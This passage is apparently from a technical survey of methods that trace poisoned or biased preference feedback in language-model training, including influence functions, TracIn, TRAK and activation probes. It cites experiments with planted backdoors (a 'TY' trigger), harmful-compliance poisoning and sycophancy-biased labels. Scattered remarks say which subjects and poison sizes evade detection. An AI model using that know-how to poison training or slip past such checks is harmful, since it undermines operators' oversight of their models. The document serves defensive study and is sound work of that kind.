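The margin stays the same in the example, but it can rise even when the bad answer is no more likely, for instance if the model starts saying "No, ask your doctor first" instead of "No, keep taking them". The margin also reflects any other difference between the two answers. If the good one is a cautious paragraph and the bad one a cheerful sentence, interactions that rewarded cheerfulness will score highly. Averaging over many prompts and wordings reduces these problems, unless every pair shares the same flaw.

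Xiao and Aranguri built their target from 150 such pairs. They generated 8,000 harmful prompts and sampled responses from the checkpoints before and after preference training, with and without a formatting instruction. They kept the prompts that produced harmful responses only from the later checkpoint and only with the instruction. For each of these prompts, they paired a harmful response with a harmless one from the earlier checkpoint. To check whether the pairs isolated the right behaviour, they averaged the difference between the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) for the harmful and harmless responses. Adding that difference to the earlier checkpoint's activations raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 29% when the requests included a formatting instruction, and barely changed it otherwise.

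The most tightly controlled target is a pair of texts that differ only in the behaviour, such as "The supplement can replace your tablets" and "The supplement cannot replace your tablets". The calculation is still a margin, but length and tone largely cancel out. This works well for a product name or a factual claim, but badly for flattery or insecure program design, because changing one word can't add them to a text. A sentence written for the purpose may also be unlike anything the model produces, and Nautiyal found that a target built outside its natural context could even point the wrong way.

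For a reward model, investigators can use the difference between its scores for the bad and good answers as the target. Whichever target they choose, they should compute it on the checkpoints from before and after the fault appeared. If the later checkpoint recommends the supplement far more often but the target has hardly changed, they have chosen the wrong target.

### The trusted set

The good answers for a margin come from a trusted set, a small collection of examples checked by people the operator trusts. The set can also serve as a broader target. The investigator measures the model's loss on these examples and looks for interactions that increased it, which can reveal harmful feedback even when there is no specific bad sentence to trace.

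The people who label the set need to know the subject. A pharmacist should check the blood-pressure answers, and a security engineer should check the code. Two people should label each example independently, and the operator should keep the set out of training and separate from ordinary user feedback. Existing preference data needs checking before use. Min and colleagues had people re-examine 100 random pairs from Anthropic's public helpfulness data, and the reviewers judged 13 labels wrong and called 18 pairs ties.

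Scores based on a trusted set measure how much a user's feedback disagrees with the people who labelled that set. Min and colleagues used this to find people who preferred long answers regardless of quality, by keeping only trusted pairs in which the better answer was the shorter one. An operator who built such a set by accident would wrongly flag users who valued thorough answers. The trusted examples must also resemble the feedback under investigation. In the main experiments, the chance that a biased training example outranked an unbiased one was 80% for length bias and 71% for flattery, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers took their trusted examples from a different dataset, it was only 62%. As few as 50 well-matched examples could be enough.

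A poisoner might get into the trusted set if the operator fills it with highly rated user interactions, or with answers from a checkpoint that is already poisoned. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested how contamination of the trusted set affects five defences for image classifiers. One poisoned image among 100 trusted ones cut a detector's success from 99.95% to 3.11%. Eight among 1,000 defeated a method for removing backdoors, raising the attack's success rate from 13% to 82%. The other three defences were less fragile, and the most robust lost about nine points of accuracy when 20 of its 100 trusted images had wrong labels. *SAGE* (2026) overstates these results when it cites them as showing that all five defences collapse below 1% contamination.

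An influence target that averages 100 text pairs may be more robust than the image detector, since each pair normally contributes about a hundredth of the total. However, a pair with an unusually large gradient would contribute more, and a trusted set with only five examples on the attacked subject would offer little protection. Human checking helps only with some kinds of poison. In Zeng and colleagues' study, inspectors were good, though not perfect, at spotting wrong labels, but they did little better than random selection when the attacker had subtly altered the images and left the labels correct. *SAGE* proposes a small verified set that includes examples labelled as poisoned, so that a defence can compare new data with both clean and poisoned examples. An operator could build such a set from confirmed attacks, but it would still depend on reviewers recognising the poison.

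### Checklist

| What the operator needs | Visible sign that it is missing |
|---|---|
| Full text of prompts and responses, with settings | Investigators have to score newly generated substitutes |
| The rule that turned reactions into rewards, and a list of discarded examples | The behaviour changes although users' reactions have not |
| Account code and time | Nobody can tell whether 200 votes came from one account or 200 |
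| The checkpoint that wrote each response, and the update that used it | The suspects include interactions that entered training after the fault appeared |
| Saved checkpoints, learning rates and optimiser records | Investigators can compute scores only for the final model |
| The same tests on every checkpoint | Users report the fault first, and nobody knows which update introduced it |
| A target that matches the behaviour | The top-ranked interactions share a length or tone but not a subject |
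| A representative trusted set | The top-ranked interactions come from honest users who disagree with the labellers |
| A trusted set free of poison | Known poisoned examples receive low scores |

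## Scoring how much each interaction changed the model

Once investigators have the logs, the checkpoints and a target, they can give every interaction an influence score. Below, w is the model's weights, L(z, w) is the training loss on an interaction z, and B(w) measures the target behaviour, such as the margin between recommending the supplement and advising against it. ∇L and ∇B are the gradients of L and B. As before, a positive score means that the interaction increased B, so if B measures something bad, the suspect interactions rank first.

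Published methods differ in what a positive score means. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, score an example by how much it reduced the model's loss on a chosen test example. This matches the convention here if the test example is the bad answer, since a lower loss makes that answer more probable. Min and colleagues use a trusted set and give positive scores to feedback that raised the loss on it. If an investigator uses trusted answers as the test examples in Garima and colleagues' method, the harmful feedback will be at the bottom of the list. The investigator can check the sign by scoring an invented upvote for the bad answer, which should come out positive.

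### Retraining without one interaction

The exact way to score an interaction is to retrain the model without it, but if one run took a day, scoring a million interactions would take about 2,700 years on the same hardware.

Even one score would be hard to measure, because training is partly random. Two runs on identical data can produce different models if they go through the examples in a different order. Suppose the share of answers recommending the supplement typically varies by one percentage point between such runs, and one vote changes it by 0.1 points. To measure that effect give or take 0.05 points, the operator would have to average 800 runs with the vote and 800 without it.

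Retraining is more practical as a test of methods that need less compute. Most of these methods assume that the effect of a set of examples is the sum of their separate scores. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) tests that assumption by training 100 to 500 models on random subsets of the data. It predicts each model's behaviour by adding up the scores of the examples that model was trained on, then compares the predicted order of the models with the actual order. An operator could run this test on a small model before relying on a method for a large one.

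### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics that estimates the result of retraining without doing it. Suppose that training has found the weights with the lowest average loss over n interactions. Now give one interaction z a little extra importance, ε, so that training minimises

(1/n) · [L(z₁, w) + … + L(zₙ, w)] + ε · L(z, w)

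At the lowest point the gradient of the total is zero. The extra term disturbs this balance by adding ε · ∇L(z, w), and the weights have to shift by some amount Δw to restore it. How far they shift depends on the Hessian, H, a table of second derivatives with one row and one column per weight. It converts a small shift in the weights into the resulting change in the average gradient. The balance returns when

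H · Δw + ε · ∇L(z, w) = 0, so Δw = −ε · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, w)

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of H. Each interaction starts with an importance of 1/n, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. Influence is the behaviour with z minus the behaviour without it. Multiplying the shift in the weights by the target's gradient gives

influence(z) ≈ −(1/n) · ∇B(w) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, w)

The formula has a minus sign because training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss. Without H⁻¹, it would only compare the direction in which z pushes the weights with the direction that increases the bad behaviour. The inverse Hessian adjusts for what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other examples. If the loss curves a tenth as much along the weights that matter for an obscure supplement as along those for common medicines, a gradient of the same size moves the supplement weights ten times as far. This is why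 an attacker should do best on subjects that attract little other feedback.

The derivation requires that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. For a simple digit classifier that meets these conditions, Koh and Liang removed each of the 500 highest-scoring examples in turn, retrained, and found that the actual changes closely matched the predicted ones. A language model's loss doesn't have a single lowest point, and operators often stop preference training after one or a few passes through the data, well before the loss stops falling. To make H invertible, researchers usually add a constant to its diagonal, which is called damping. The scores depend on the constant chosen, so for language models they serve more as approximate rankings than as predictions of what retraining would do.

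The Hessian is also very large, with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with seven billion weights. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by approximating the product H⁻¹ · ∇B(w) directly. An investigator computes that product once for each target and then needs only one gradient and one dot product for each interaction.

### TracIn

Garima and colleagues' method, TracIn, follows the training that actually took place instead of imagining a different dataset. In the simplest kind of training, one step on interaction z changes the weights by −η · ∇L(z, w), where η is the learning rate. For a small step, the behaviour changes by about its gradient times the change in the weights:

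change in B ≈ −η · ∇B(w) · ∇L(z, w)

TracIn adds these changes up over every step that used z. Doing so exactly would require the weights at every step, so the practical version uses saved checkpoints w₁, w₂, … with learning rates η₁, η₂, …:

score(z) = −[η₁ · ∇B(w₁) · ∇L(z, w₁) + η₂ · ∇B(w₂) · ∇L(z, w₂) + …]

If a training step uses several interactions at once, the investigator assigns each one its share of the step. If the optimizer is Adam, the investigator has to replace ∇L with Adam's rescaled gradient.

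The checkpoint formula treats every interaction as if training had used it once between one checkpoint and the next. It even gives a score to an interaction that training never used, so investigators need the record of which interactions each update used.

TracIn also treats copies differently than leave-out retraining does. When fifty accounts submit the same vote, an accurate leave-out score may be near zero for all fifty, whereas TracIn scores each copy by how much training on it changed the target. In the exact version, the scores of all the training examples add up to the change in the target between the start and end of training. An investigator can compare the sum of the approximate scores with the measured change to see how much error the approximations add to the total.

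However, TracIn measures each example's effect at the time the model trains on it and ignores what later training does to that effect. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiment, clean preference training suppressed a backdoor that poisoned fine-tuning had planted. TracIn would still give the poisoned examples high scores, offset by negative scores for the later clean ones. These scores could be useful to an operator worried that someone might revive the backdoor, but they don't predict how removing the poisoned examples would change the final model.

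### Gradients of preference losses

Both methods need ∇L for the loss that training used. When a user chooses response A over response B, the loss of a reward model r is −log σ(r(A) − r(B)), and its gradient is

∇L = −[1 − σ(r(A) − r(B))] · [∇r(A) − ∇r(B)]

The second bracket is the direction that raises A's score relative to B's. The first bracket, the gradient weight, is the probability the reward model gave to the choice the user did not make. The weight is therefore 0.05 when the model gave the user's choice a 95% probability, and 0.95 when it gave that choice a 5% probability.

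These scores measure a vote's effect on the reward model only. How strongly the language model learns the preference depends on the second stage of training.

DPO has the same structure, with β · g in place of r, where g compares a response's probability under the changing and frozen copies of the model. The frozen copy's weights never change, so they contribute nothing to the gradient except through the gradient weight:

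∇L = −β · [1 − σ(β · [g(A) − g(B)])] · [∇log p(A) − ∇log p(B)]

Here p(A) is the probability that the changing model assigns to response A. At the start, g is zero for every response, so every pair has the same gradient weight of 0.5, no matter how implausible the user's choice is.

For KTO, let g₀ be the baseline estimated from other examples in the batch and let u = β · (g − g₀). The loss is λ · [1 − σ(u)] for a response the user liked and λ · σ(u) for one the user disliked, where λ is a constant with which the operator can give upvotes and downvotes different importance. The gradients are

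liked: ∇L = −λβ · σ(u) · [1 − σ(u)] · ∇log p(response)

disliked: ∇L = +λβ · σ(u) · [1 − σ(u)] · ∇log p(response)

The quantity σ(u) · [1 − σ(u)] is largest, at 0.25, when g equals the baseline, and falls below 0.02 when u reaches 4 or −4. So under KTO, an upvote for a response that training has pushed far below the baseline barely changes the model's weights and scores near zero, whereas under DPO a choice keeps a large weight in the gradient as long as the model disagrees with it. Training software treats the baseline as a fixed number when it computes the gradient, but an interaction also shifts the baseline for other examples in its batch, which these scores miss.

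### A two-feature example

Suppose a reward model uses only two features of a response, its accuracy and its flattery. The reward is the dot product of these features with the weights w = (weight on accuracy, weight on flattery). For each vote, d is the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's features. The gradient of the loss is then −[1 − σ(w · d)] · d.

An investigator suspects that someone is teaching the model to reward flattery at the expense of accuracy. The target is the weight on flattery minus the weight on accuracy, whose gradient is t = (−1, 1). With a learning rate of 1, the score at one checkpoint is

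score = [1 − σ(w · d)] · (t · d)

Early in training, the model favors accurate responses and flattery has no effect, so w = (1, 0). A poisoned vote is for a flattering response over an accurate one, so d = (−1, 1). Then w · d is −1, which makes the gradient weight 1 − σ(−1) = 0.73. Since t · d is 2, the score is 1.46. By the end of training, the poisoned votes have changed w to (0.5, 2). Now w · d is 1.5, the gradient weight is 0.18, and the score of the same vote is only 0.36.

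| Vote | d | Score at w = (1, 0) | Score at w = (0.5, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned vote for flattery over accuracy | (−1, 1) | 1.46 | 0.36 |
| Honest vote for accuracy | (1, 0) | −0.27 | −0.38 |
| Honest vote for warmth | (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Honest user's mistaken vote for a less accurate response | (−1, 0) | 0.73 | 0.62 |

An investigator with only the final checkpoint would rank the honest mistake above the poisoned vote. By then, the model has already learned the poisoner's preference, so the poisoned vote changes it very little. The mistake changes the model more because the model still somewhat prefers accurate answers. Adding the scores from both checkpoints, as TracIn does, puts the poisoned vote first again, with a score of 1.83 against 1.35 for the mistake.

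Garima and colleagues found the same effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits. Scores from a checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with scores computed from every training step than scores from the last checkpoint did. By the end, the loss had flattened and the gradients were small.

### Renormalised influence

The mistaken vote gets a high score because the model still gives it a low probability. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, showed how badly this can mislead an investigator. They trained image classifiers to tell frogs from aeroplanes on 10,000 photographs, and added 150 images of handwritten zeros labelled "aeroplane". Classifiers trained without the zeros labelled new zeros as aeroplanes about half the time, while those trained with them always did. The added zeros were plainly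 the cause, but none of the four standard methods they tried consistently ranked them among the five most influential examples, and influence functions ranked frogs highest.

The classifiers had learned the zeros quickly because they looked like nothing else in the data. For most of training, the loss on a typical zero was several orders of magnitude smaller than on a typical photograph, so its gradient was smaller too. Models often learn poisoned examples quickly when the examples resemble one another, because training on each one helps the model fit the rest.

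Hammoudeh and Lowd's remedy is to divide each gradient by its length before multiplying. Applied to TracIn, this gives a sum of cosines, which measure only whether two gradients point in similar directions:

score(z) = −Σ η · [∇B · ∇L(z)] / [length of ∇B × length of ∇L(z)]

with one term for each checkpoint. In the two-feature example the gradient weight cancels out. The poisoned vote gets 1.00 at both checkpoints, while the vote for warmth and the mistaken vote each get 0.71. In a deep network the directions also change during training, so earlier checkpoints still add information.

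The renormalised score leaves out the size of the gradient, even though a larger gradient does move the model further. An interaction with a tiny effect can therefore rank first if its gradient points in exactly the right direction. The scores also no longer estimate how much the behaviour would change without each interaction, so an investigator can't add them up to predict the effect of removing fifty votes.

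A second version of the method divides each layer's part of the gradient by its own length. In one of the image classifiers, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the weights but accounted for more than half of the gradient's length. Without this step, those two layers would have largely determined the scores.

Hammoudeh and Lowd also used the scores to identify what an attacker was targeting. For each input the operator is worried about, they score every training example and examine the distribution of scores. A normal prediction usually has many weak influences and few strong ones, while an attacked prediction has a cluster of training examples with unusually high scores, because a small number of poisoned examples had to change it. The method measures how far each score lies above the median, in units of the typical spread between scores, then ranks the inputs by, for example, their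 tenth-highest value. The median is a better baseline than the mean because the poisoned examples would pull the mean up, making themselves look less unusual.

An operator could apply this to the model's answers to a thousand prompts about health products, without first deciding which answers looked wrong. If the tenth-highest value was far greater for the question about blood-pressure tablets than for the others, that question would be worth investigating. But the method only covers prompts that someone thought to include. Attacks with fewer examples than the chosen rank, here ten, are hard to detect. An attack that supplied a tenth of the data might also go undetected, because its examples would no longer be outliers.

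The 2022 experiments covered four attacks on classifiers of images, speech and text. The largest classifier, which judged whether film reviews were positive, had 125 million weights, and the attackers had added 50 poisoned examples to 67,349 clean ones. Once the researchers had the attacked phrase, they repeatedly removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained the classifier until it judged the phrase correctly. This removed nearly all the poison and about 13 clean reviews (0.02%). In the hardest case, an attack on the classification of a single photograph, the target ranked first in about three out of four trials. All four attacks were on classifiers with a fixed set of labels, which makes the attacked output easier to define than it is for a chatbot.

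### Cheaper gradients and cheaper curvature

The full formulas are too expensive for a large language model, and every shortcut changes the scores in some way.

One shortcut is to compute gradients for fewer weights. Many operators fine-tune with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. Min and colleagues used 42 million LoRA weights, added to a model with eight billion. If the operator trained only the added weights, the investigator loses nothing by ignoring the others, because they never changed. If the operator trained all the weights, the investigator has to train LoRA weights afterwards. Xiao and Aranguri did this to test LESS, a gradient method that accounts for Adam, on OLMo 2. They trained the added weights on a random 5% of the preference data and used them to score all the pairs. Scores computed this way are for a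 smaller training run that resembles the real one, and they will be wrong wherever the two runs differ.

Sketching, the random compression that Min and colleagues used to shrink their gradients, adds noise to the scores. Two unrelated gradients have a cosine of zero, but the cosine estimated from sketches of k numbers is typically within about 1/√k of zero. That is 0.004 for 65,536 numbers and 0.011 for the 8,192 that Xiao and Aranguri used. Among a million unrelated interactions, the highest score would reach roughly 0.02 with the larger sketch and 0.05 with the smaller one by chance. Strong poison would score above that, but many weakly aligned votes might not.

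TRAK, a method from Park and colleagues, uses sketches to avoid the full Hessian. It approximates the model's output as a linear function of the weights, which turns the problem into logistic regression, for which statisticians already have good estimates of the effect of leaving out an example. It then sketches each gradient to length k, so the curvature becomes a k-by-k matrix. It averages the scores over several separately trained models to reduce the effect of random variation in training.

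This suits reward models and DPO, since the difference between two responses has the same role as the output in logistic regression. It suits KTO less well, because Park and colleagues' derivation requires a loss that is convex in the model's output, meaning it always curves upwards. KTO's loss for a liked response curves downwards when the response is below the baseline.

Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, worked out how much error each step of TRAK introduces. The leave-out estimate is accurate, but the straight-line assumption and the sketch can both cause large errors, so TRAK may rank examples quite differently from their true order. It still separates strongly influential examples from weak ones, although in their analysis the gap narrows as the sketch gets shorter. An operator could use the scores to list suspects, but couldn't conclude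 that the account in third place is guiltier than the one in thirtieth. Tong and colleagues proved their main results for models with fewer weights than training examples, whereas a language model usually has far more weights than the operator has interactions.

Other methods keep the structure of influence functions and simplify the Hessian. EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, treats each layer separately, ignoring how weights in different layers affect one another. It approximates each layer's curvature from two smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs, and assumes that the inputs and gradients vary independently. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the two tables have 34 million entries in total, compared with 280 trillion in the layer's full Hessian.

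*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) was the first work to use EK-FAC for this purpose and the first to apply influence functions to language models with at least 810 million weights. The researchers traced responses written by a finished assistant, but scoring took so much computation that they used models smaller than the assistant's own. They scored only pretraining text, so their results show where a possible response came from but not why the assistant chose it. The most influential texts changed considerably with model size, and the researchers were unsure how well their conclusions applied to the full-sized model. An operator who scores votes on a smaller model also risks drawing conclusions that don't hold for its real one.

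DataInf, which Min and colleagues used, makes a cruder simplification. The Hessian is an average over all training examples and is hard to invert, so DataInf inverts each example's contribution separately, which is easy, and averages the results. The result can differ a lot from the true inverse. For example, if two examples have curvatures of 1 and 9, their average is 5, whose inverse is 0.2, but the average of their separate inverses is about 0.56. The advantage is that the whole calculation reduces to dot products between gradients, which the investigator can compute from sketches.

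### Activations instead of weight gradients

Some recent methods use a language model's activations instead of weight gradients. Activations are the lists of numbers the model computes, one list for each token at each layer. Researchers have found that directions in these lists often correspond to recognisable traits, such as refusing a request. Xiao and Aranguri describe both the target and the training data as such directions.

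Their target direction is the averaged difference in activations between harmful and harmless responses. For each training pair, they run the prompt with the chosen response through the checkpoint from before preference training, then do the same with the rejected response. They average the activations over the tokens of each response and subtract the second average from the first. The score is the cosine between this difference and the target direction:

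score(pair) = cosine(average for chosen − average for rejected, target direction)

To pick one layer for the comparison, they tried adding the target direction to the activations at each layer from 16 to 26. They chose layer 20 because adding the direction there was among the most effective ways of producing the harmful behaviour.

This is close to comparing t and d in the two-feature example without the gradient weight. A pair's score doesn't depend on whether the model already ranked the user's choice higher, on the learning rate, or on the order of training. The score therefore measures what training on a pair would teach the model, and only retraining can show how much the model learned from it. The method also needs a rejected response for every chosen one. A single thumbs-up doesn't come with one, so an operator that trains with KTO would have to generate one. Xiao and Aranguri tested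 the method only with DPO.

The same calculation can reveal behaviours that nobody was looking for. Xiao and Aranguri took a random sample of user prompts and computed the difference in activations between the earlier and later checkpoints' responses to each one. They compared each difference with every training pair in a sample and put the cosines in a table, with one row per prompt and one column per pair. An algorithm then grouped rows and columns with similar values. One group contained short greetings to which the later model gave longer replies, and another contained responses with bold titles. A third contained harmful requests with detailed instructions, along with the training pairs whose chosen response had complied with such requests. People still had to read the groups and decide which mattered.

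Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, argue that weight gradients are a poor basis for attribution because an example's effect is spread thinly over billions of weights. Their method, representation gradient tracing, takes the gradient with respect to the activations instead, which shows how the model's internal state would have to change to make the response more likely. For each training example and each bad response, they join two lists of numbers:

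signature = (activations at the last token of the prompt, gradient at the first token of the response)

The influence score is the cosine similarity between two signatures. Each signature has one part that summarises what the prompt was about and another that indicates how the model should begin its response. Both parts come from the layer whose activations differ most from the previous layer's, or from the last layer if no single layer stands out.

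Li and colleagues tested this on models that learn to copy example responses, where it ranked the planted examples far above those chosen by gradient methods. The first part of the signature could cause trouble with votes, because an upvote and a downvote on the same response have identical activations at the end of the prompt and differ only in their gradients, which point in opposite directions. The cosine mostly reflects whichever part has the larger numbers, so if the activations dominate, a poisoner who upvoted a falsehood and an honest user who downvoted it could get nearly the same score. The second part, the gradient, comes from the start of the response, so it may carry little information about a false claim made three sentences later.

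The method can also score individual words by comparing the gradient at each token of a training response with the combined gradients of the bad response. This uses values it has already calculated. If an interaction about blood-pressure tablets ranks highly, a reviewer could see whether the match comes from "can replace your tablets" or from a friendly opening that thousands of honest users also liked.

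## How well influence scores find bad feedback in a fixed dataset

An influence method is easiest to test on a dataset that stays the same while the model trains on it. Researchers can plant bad examples, score every example, and count how many of the planted ones rank near the top. The result depends on the kind of bad example they plant. Random errors, such as misclicks, push the model in many directions and largely cancel out. Raters with a shared bias push it in one direction without meaning any harm. Deliberate poison also pushes in one direction, but usually on a narrow subject and with few examples, so a method that finds biased raters may still miss a poisoner.

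### Raters who prefer long or flattering answers

Min and colleagues simulated biased raters in Anthropic's public helpfulness data. In one training set of 15,000 pairs, they reversed 6.56% of the labels, about 980, to favour the longer response. In another, they reversed 4.17%, about 630, to favour the response that two language models had rated as more sycophantic. They trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B on each training set, then used a trusted set for each bias to compute an influence score for every training pair. The trusted set for length had 2,629 pairs in which the better response was shorter, and the trusted set for sycophancy had 171 in which the better response was less sycophantic.

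Influence scores had an AUC (the chance that a reversed label outranks an untouched one) of 80% for length and 71% for flattery. Four statistics that take less compute, such as the reward model's uncertainty about a pair, had AUCs of 53% to 62%.

At these rates, most flagged pairs would be false alarms, because few labels were reversed. A threshold that catches 80% of the length-biased labels would also flag 34% of the untouched ones. An operator would then flag about 790 reversed labels and 4,700 untouched ones, so six out of seven flagged pairs would be false alarms. For flattery, the operator would flag about 500 reversed labels and 7,300 untouched ones.

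Some of those false alarms were probably real mistakes by the original raters. Min and colleagues repeated the length experiment on the original labels and had four people, two of them authors, re-examine the 100 highest-scoring pairs without seeing the labels. The reviewers judged 47 of the labels wrong, compared with 13 in a random sample. For flattery, they judged 55 wrong, compared with 33. An investigator with time to read only 100 interactions would therefore find more bad labels by reading those with the highest scores than by choosing at random.

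A language-model judge came fairly close to influence functions at finding length-biased labels. The researchers gave GPT-4o three examples and asked it which response in each pair was more helpful. At the same false-alarm rate, influence functions caught 5.3% more of the length-biased labels and 14.8% more of the flattery-biased ones. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model might do better. The researchers also asked only about helpfulness, whereas an investigator who suspected flattery could ask about it directly.

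To find length-biased votes, an operator could count words, a baseline that Min and colleagues did not include. Flagging every vote for the longer response would catch all the reversed labels, but also many honest ones, since the longer response won in 57% of the validation pairs. This rule would take almost no compute, and if the proportion in the training data was similar, its AUC would be about 70%, which is worse than influence functions but better than the four statistics.

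### Why better data may barely improve the model

Min and colleagues also reversed the labels with the highest scores and retrained the reward model. In the length experiment, reversing 9.84% of the labels raised accuracy on the trusted pairs from 50% to 64%. A model trained on the original labels, without the planted bias, reached 59%.

However, accuracy on pairs in which the longer response was better fell from 45% to 38%. Overall accuracy, weighting the two groups by size, rose from about 47% to 49%. Even the model trained on the original labels scored about 49% overall, no better than guessing, so the experiment can't show how much relabelling would help a competent reward model. The gain on the trusted pairs is probably also inflated, because the scores that determined which labels to reverse came from those pairs.

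Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, looked for ordinary labelling errors and did not plant any bad labels. They used about 8,500 human choices between two summaries of the same text. To save computation, they left the original text out of the model's input, so the model could not check whether a summary was accurate. They trained a reward model based on Llama-3.2-1B and scored each choice by its estimated influence on 100 randomly selected validation pairs. They then removed the choices that seemed most harmful and retrained the model.

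The best result was a 1.5% rise in accuracy after removing 10% of the data, but the rise was not statistically significant. Accuracy measured on 1,000 test pairs, the number used here, typically varies by about 1.5 percentage points through chance alone. Removing 15% of the data barely changed accuracy, which could save some computation but is little evidence of how well influence scores find poisoned feedback.

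Fein and Aranguiz-Dias also tried a simpler score that compares gradients without the inverse Hessian, which corrects for how strongly the other examples resist a change. This score found harmful choices about as well as random selection did, but it was better than influence functions at finding helpful ones. Removing the 30% of choices it ranked as most helpful lowered the reward model's accuracy to chance, while removing the 30% that influence functions ranked highest left accuracy at roughly 56%. This suggests that the correction matters more for finding bad feedback than for finding good feedback, though the evidence is from one small dataset.

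The validation pairs came from the same kind of raters as the training data, so they presumably contained similar errors. The paper cites an estimate that 20–40% of human preference data is noisy. If a quarter of the validation labels are wrong, they partly cancel the correct ones and weaken the signal that separates good feedback from bad. Random errors in the training data also cancel each other to some extent, so even correctly identifying and removing them has limited benefit.

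Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a defence against deliberate poison works, because such poison can change one behaviour while barely affecting general test scores. An operator should measure the target behaviour before and after removing the suspected feedback.

### A harmful behaviour in real preference data

Xiao and Aranguri did this for OLMo 2, which sometimes complied with harmful requests that ended with a formatting instruction. The model's preference data contained 378,341 pairs of responses from 20 language models, and GPT-4o graded the responses to decide which to prefer. In some pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Nobody had planted these pairs. They resembled feedback from a biased rater, here GPT-4o, more than random noise or deliberate poison.

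The researchers ranked all the pairs with the activation probe, which is their own method of comparing activations, with the gradient method LESS, and with a language-model judge. The judge used no attribution. It rated the toxicity of both responses and ranked pairs by the difference. The researchers then removed the highest-ranked pairs, or switched their labels, and retrained the model from the checkpoint before preference training. They tested each new model by sampling 100 responses to each of 120 harmful requests that included a formatting instruction. The original model complied 7.6% of the time.

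| Ranking method | Cost of ranking | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | None | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| LESS | $320 | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% | 2.5% |
| Activation probe | $30 | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| Language-model judge | $500 | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% | 3.7% |

All three methods found pairs that contributed to the behaviour, since removing them helped far more than removing random pairs. But when the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs, less than 1% of the data, the judge did best, even though it had no access to the model's weights or activations. The probe did best at 30,000 pairs, but some of its lead could be due to chance. It beat the judge by 0.7 percentage points, while the three models trained after random removals differed by as much as 1.5 points.

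The probe's clearest advantage was its low cost. An operator could probably make judging cheaper with a small toxicity classifier, which Xiao and Aranguri did not test in this comparison.

Switching the labels of 30,000 pairs reduced harmful compliance further, but it also lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 72.5% to between 68% and 69.4%, depending on the ranking method. Switching the labels of randomly chosen pairs also reduced harmful compliance, to 5.0%, so the choice of pairs accounts for only part of the improvement.

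Grouping the scores by source worked even better. Xiao and Aranguri calculated what share of each source model's preferred responses appeared among the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs, then removed all data from the four models with the highest shares. Harmful compliance fell to 2.3% with the probe and to 1.2% with a variant that compared each pair with each of the 150 examples used to build the probe and kept the highest similarity. An operator could group interactions by account in the same way, although removing everything from a suspicious account would also discard its harmless feedback.

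### Harmful examples and backdoors planted on purpose

Li and colleagues tested representation gradient tracing, which compares activations and their gradients, on deliberately poisoned data. They fine-tuned three models with seven or eight billion weights to copy example responses. In one test, they mixed 250 harmful examples with 4,750 ordinary instructions, and the resulting models complied with at least 99% of harmful requests. They then used the method to rank the training examples for each harmful answer. On average, 97% to 99% of the top 250 were planted examples, compared with 24% to 29% for LESS, the strongest of the gradient methods.

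In a second test, they planted a backdoor by adding the trigger "TY" to the start of 250 prompts and changing the sentiment of the responses. Representation gradient tracing again found nearly all the poisoned examples. LESS did little better than the 5% expected from random selection, because the poisoned examples were otherwise very similar to the clean ones.

The researchers also planted 100 false facts among 1,000 examples. One gave silver the chemical symbol for sodium. This time, between 88% and 98% of the top 100 examples were planted, compared with at most 43% for standard influence functions.

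Response length explains part of the difference. Li and colleagues found that short responses tend to have larger gradients. A method that multiplies gradients without correcting for their size can therefore rank a short, harmless response above the poison. This could be a particular problem with chat logs, where many responses are only a few words long.

Representation gradient tracing was also faster than LESS, taking 0.43 hours compared with 140 when the researchers trained all the weights of a seven-billion-weight model instead of a small added set.

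Influence scores found these examples with near-perfect precision, but simpler methods might have worked too. The main comparisons were with other gradient methods. A content classifier would probably have flagged many of the harmful responses among ordinary instructions, and a text search could have found every prompt that began with "TY". An investigator wouldn't know the trigger in advance, but could look for unusual words shared by the prompts behind the bad responses.

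Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) made the missing comparison in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations and used other unsafe examples as the target. In a harder version, they added safe lookalikes, such as refusals of harmful requests. The scores below measure how well each method ranked the unsafe examples above the rest. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.01.

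| Method | Without safe lookalikes | With safe lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.269 | 0.253 |
| Activation similarity, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| LESS, Pythia-1B | 0.704 | 0.515 |

Activation similarity, which Jiao and colleagues treat as a simple baseline rather than an attribution method, almost solved the easier version. In the harder version, it and LESS wrongly flagged many refusals as unsafe because the refusals matched the unsafe examples in subject and style. The performance of the two dedicated safety classifiers hardly changed. Jiao and colleagues also retrained the model without the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest and reported that it became safer. LESS was therefore useful, but a good classifier ranked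 the examples better.

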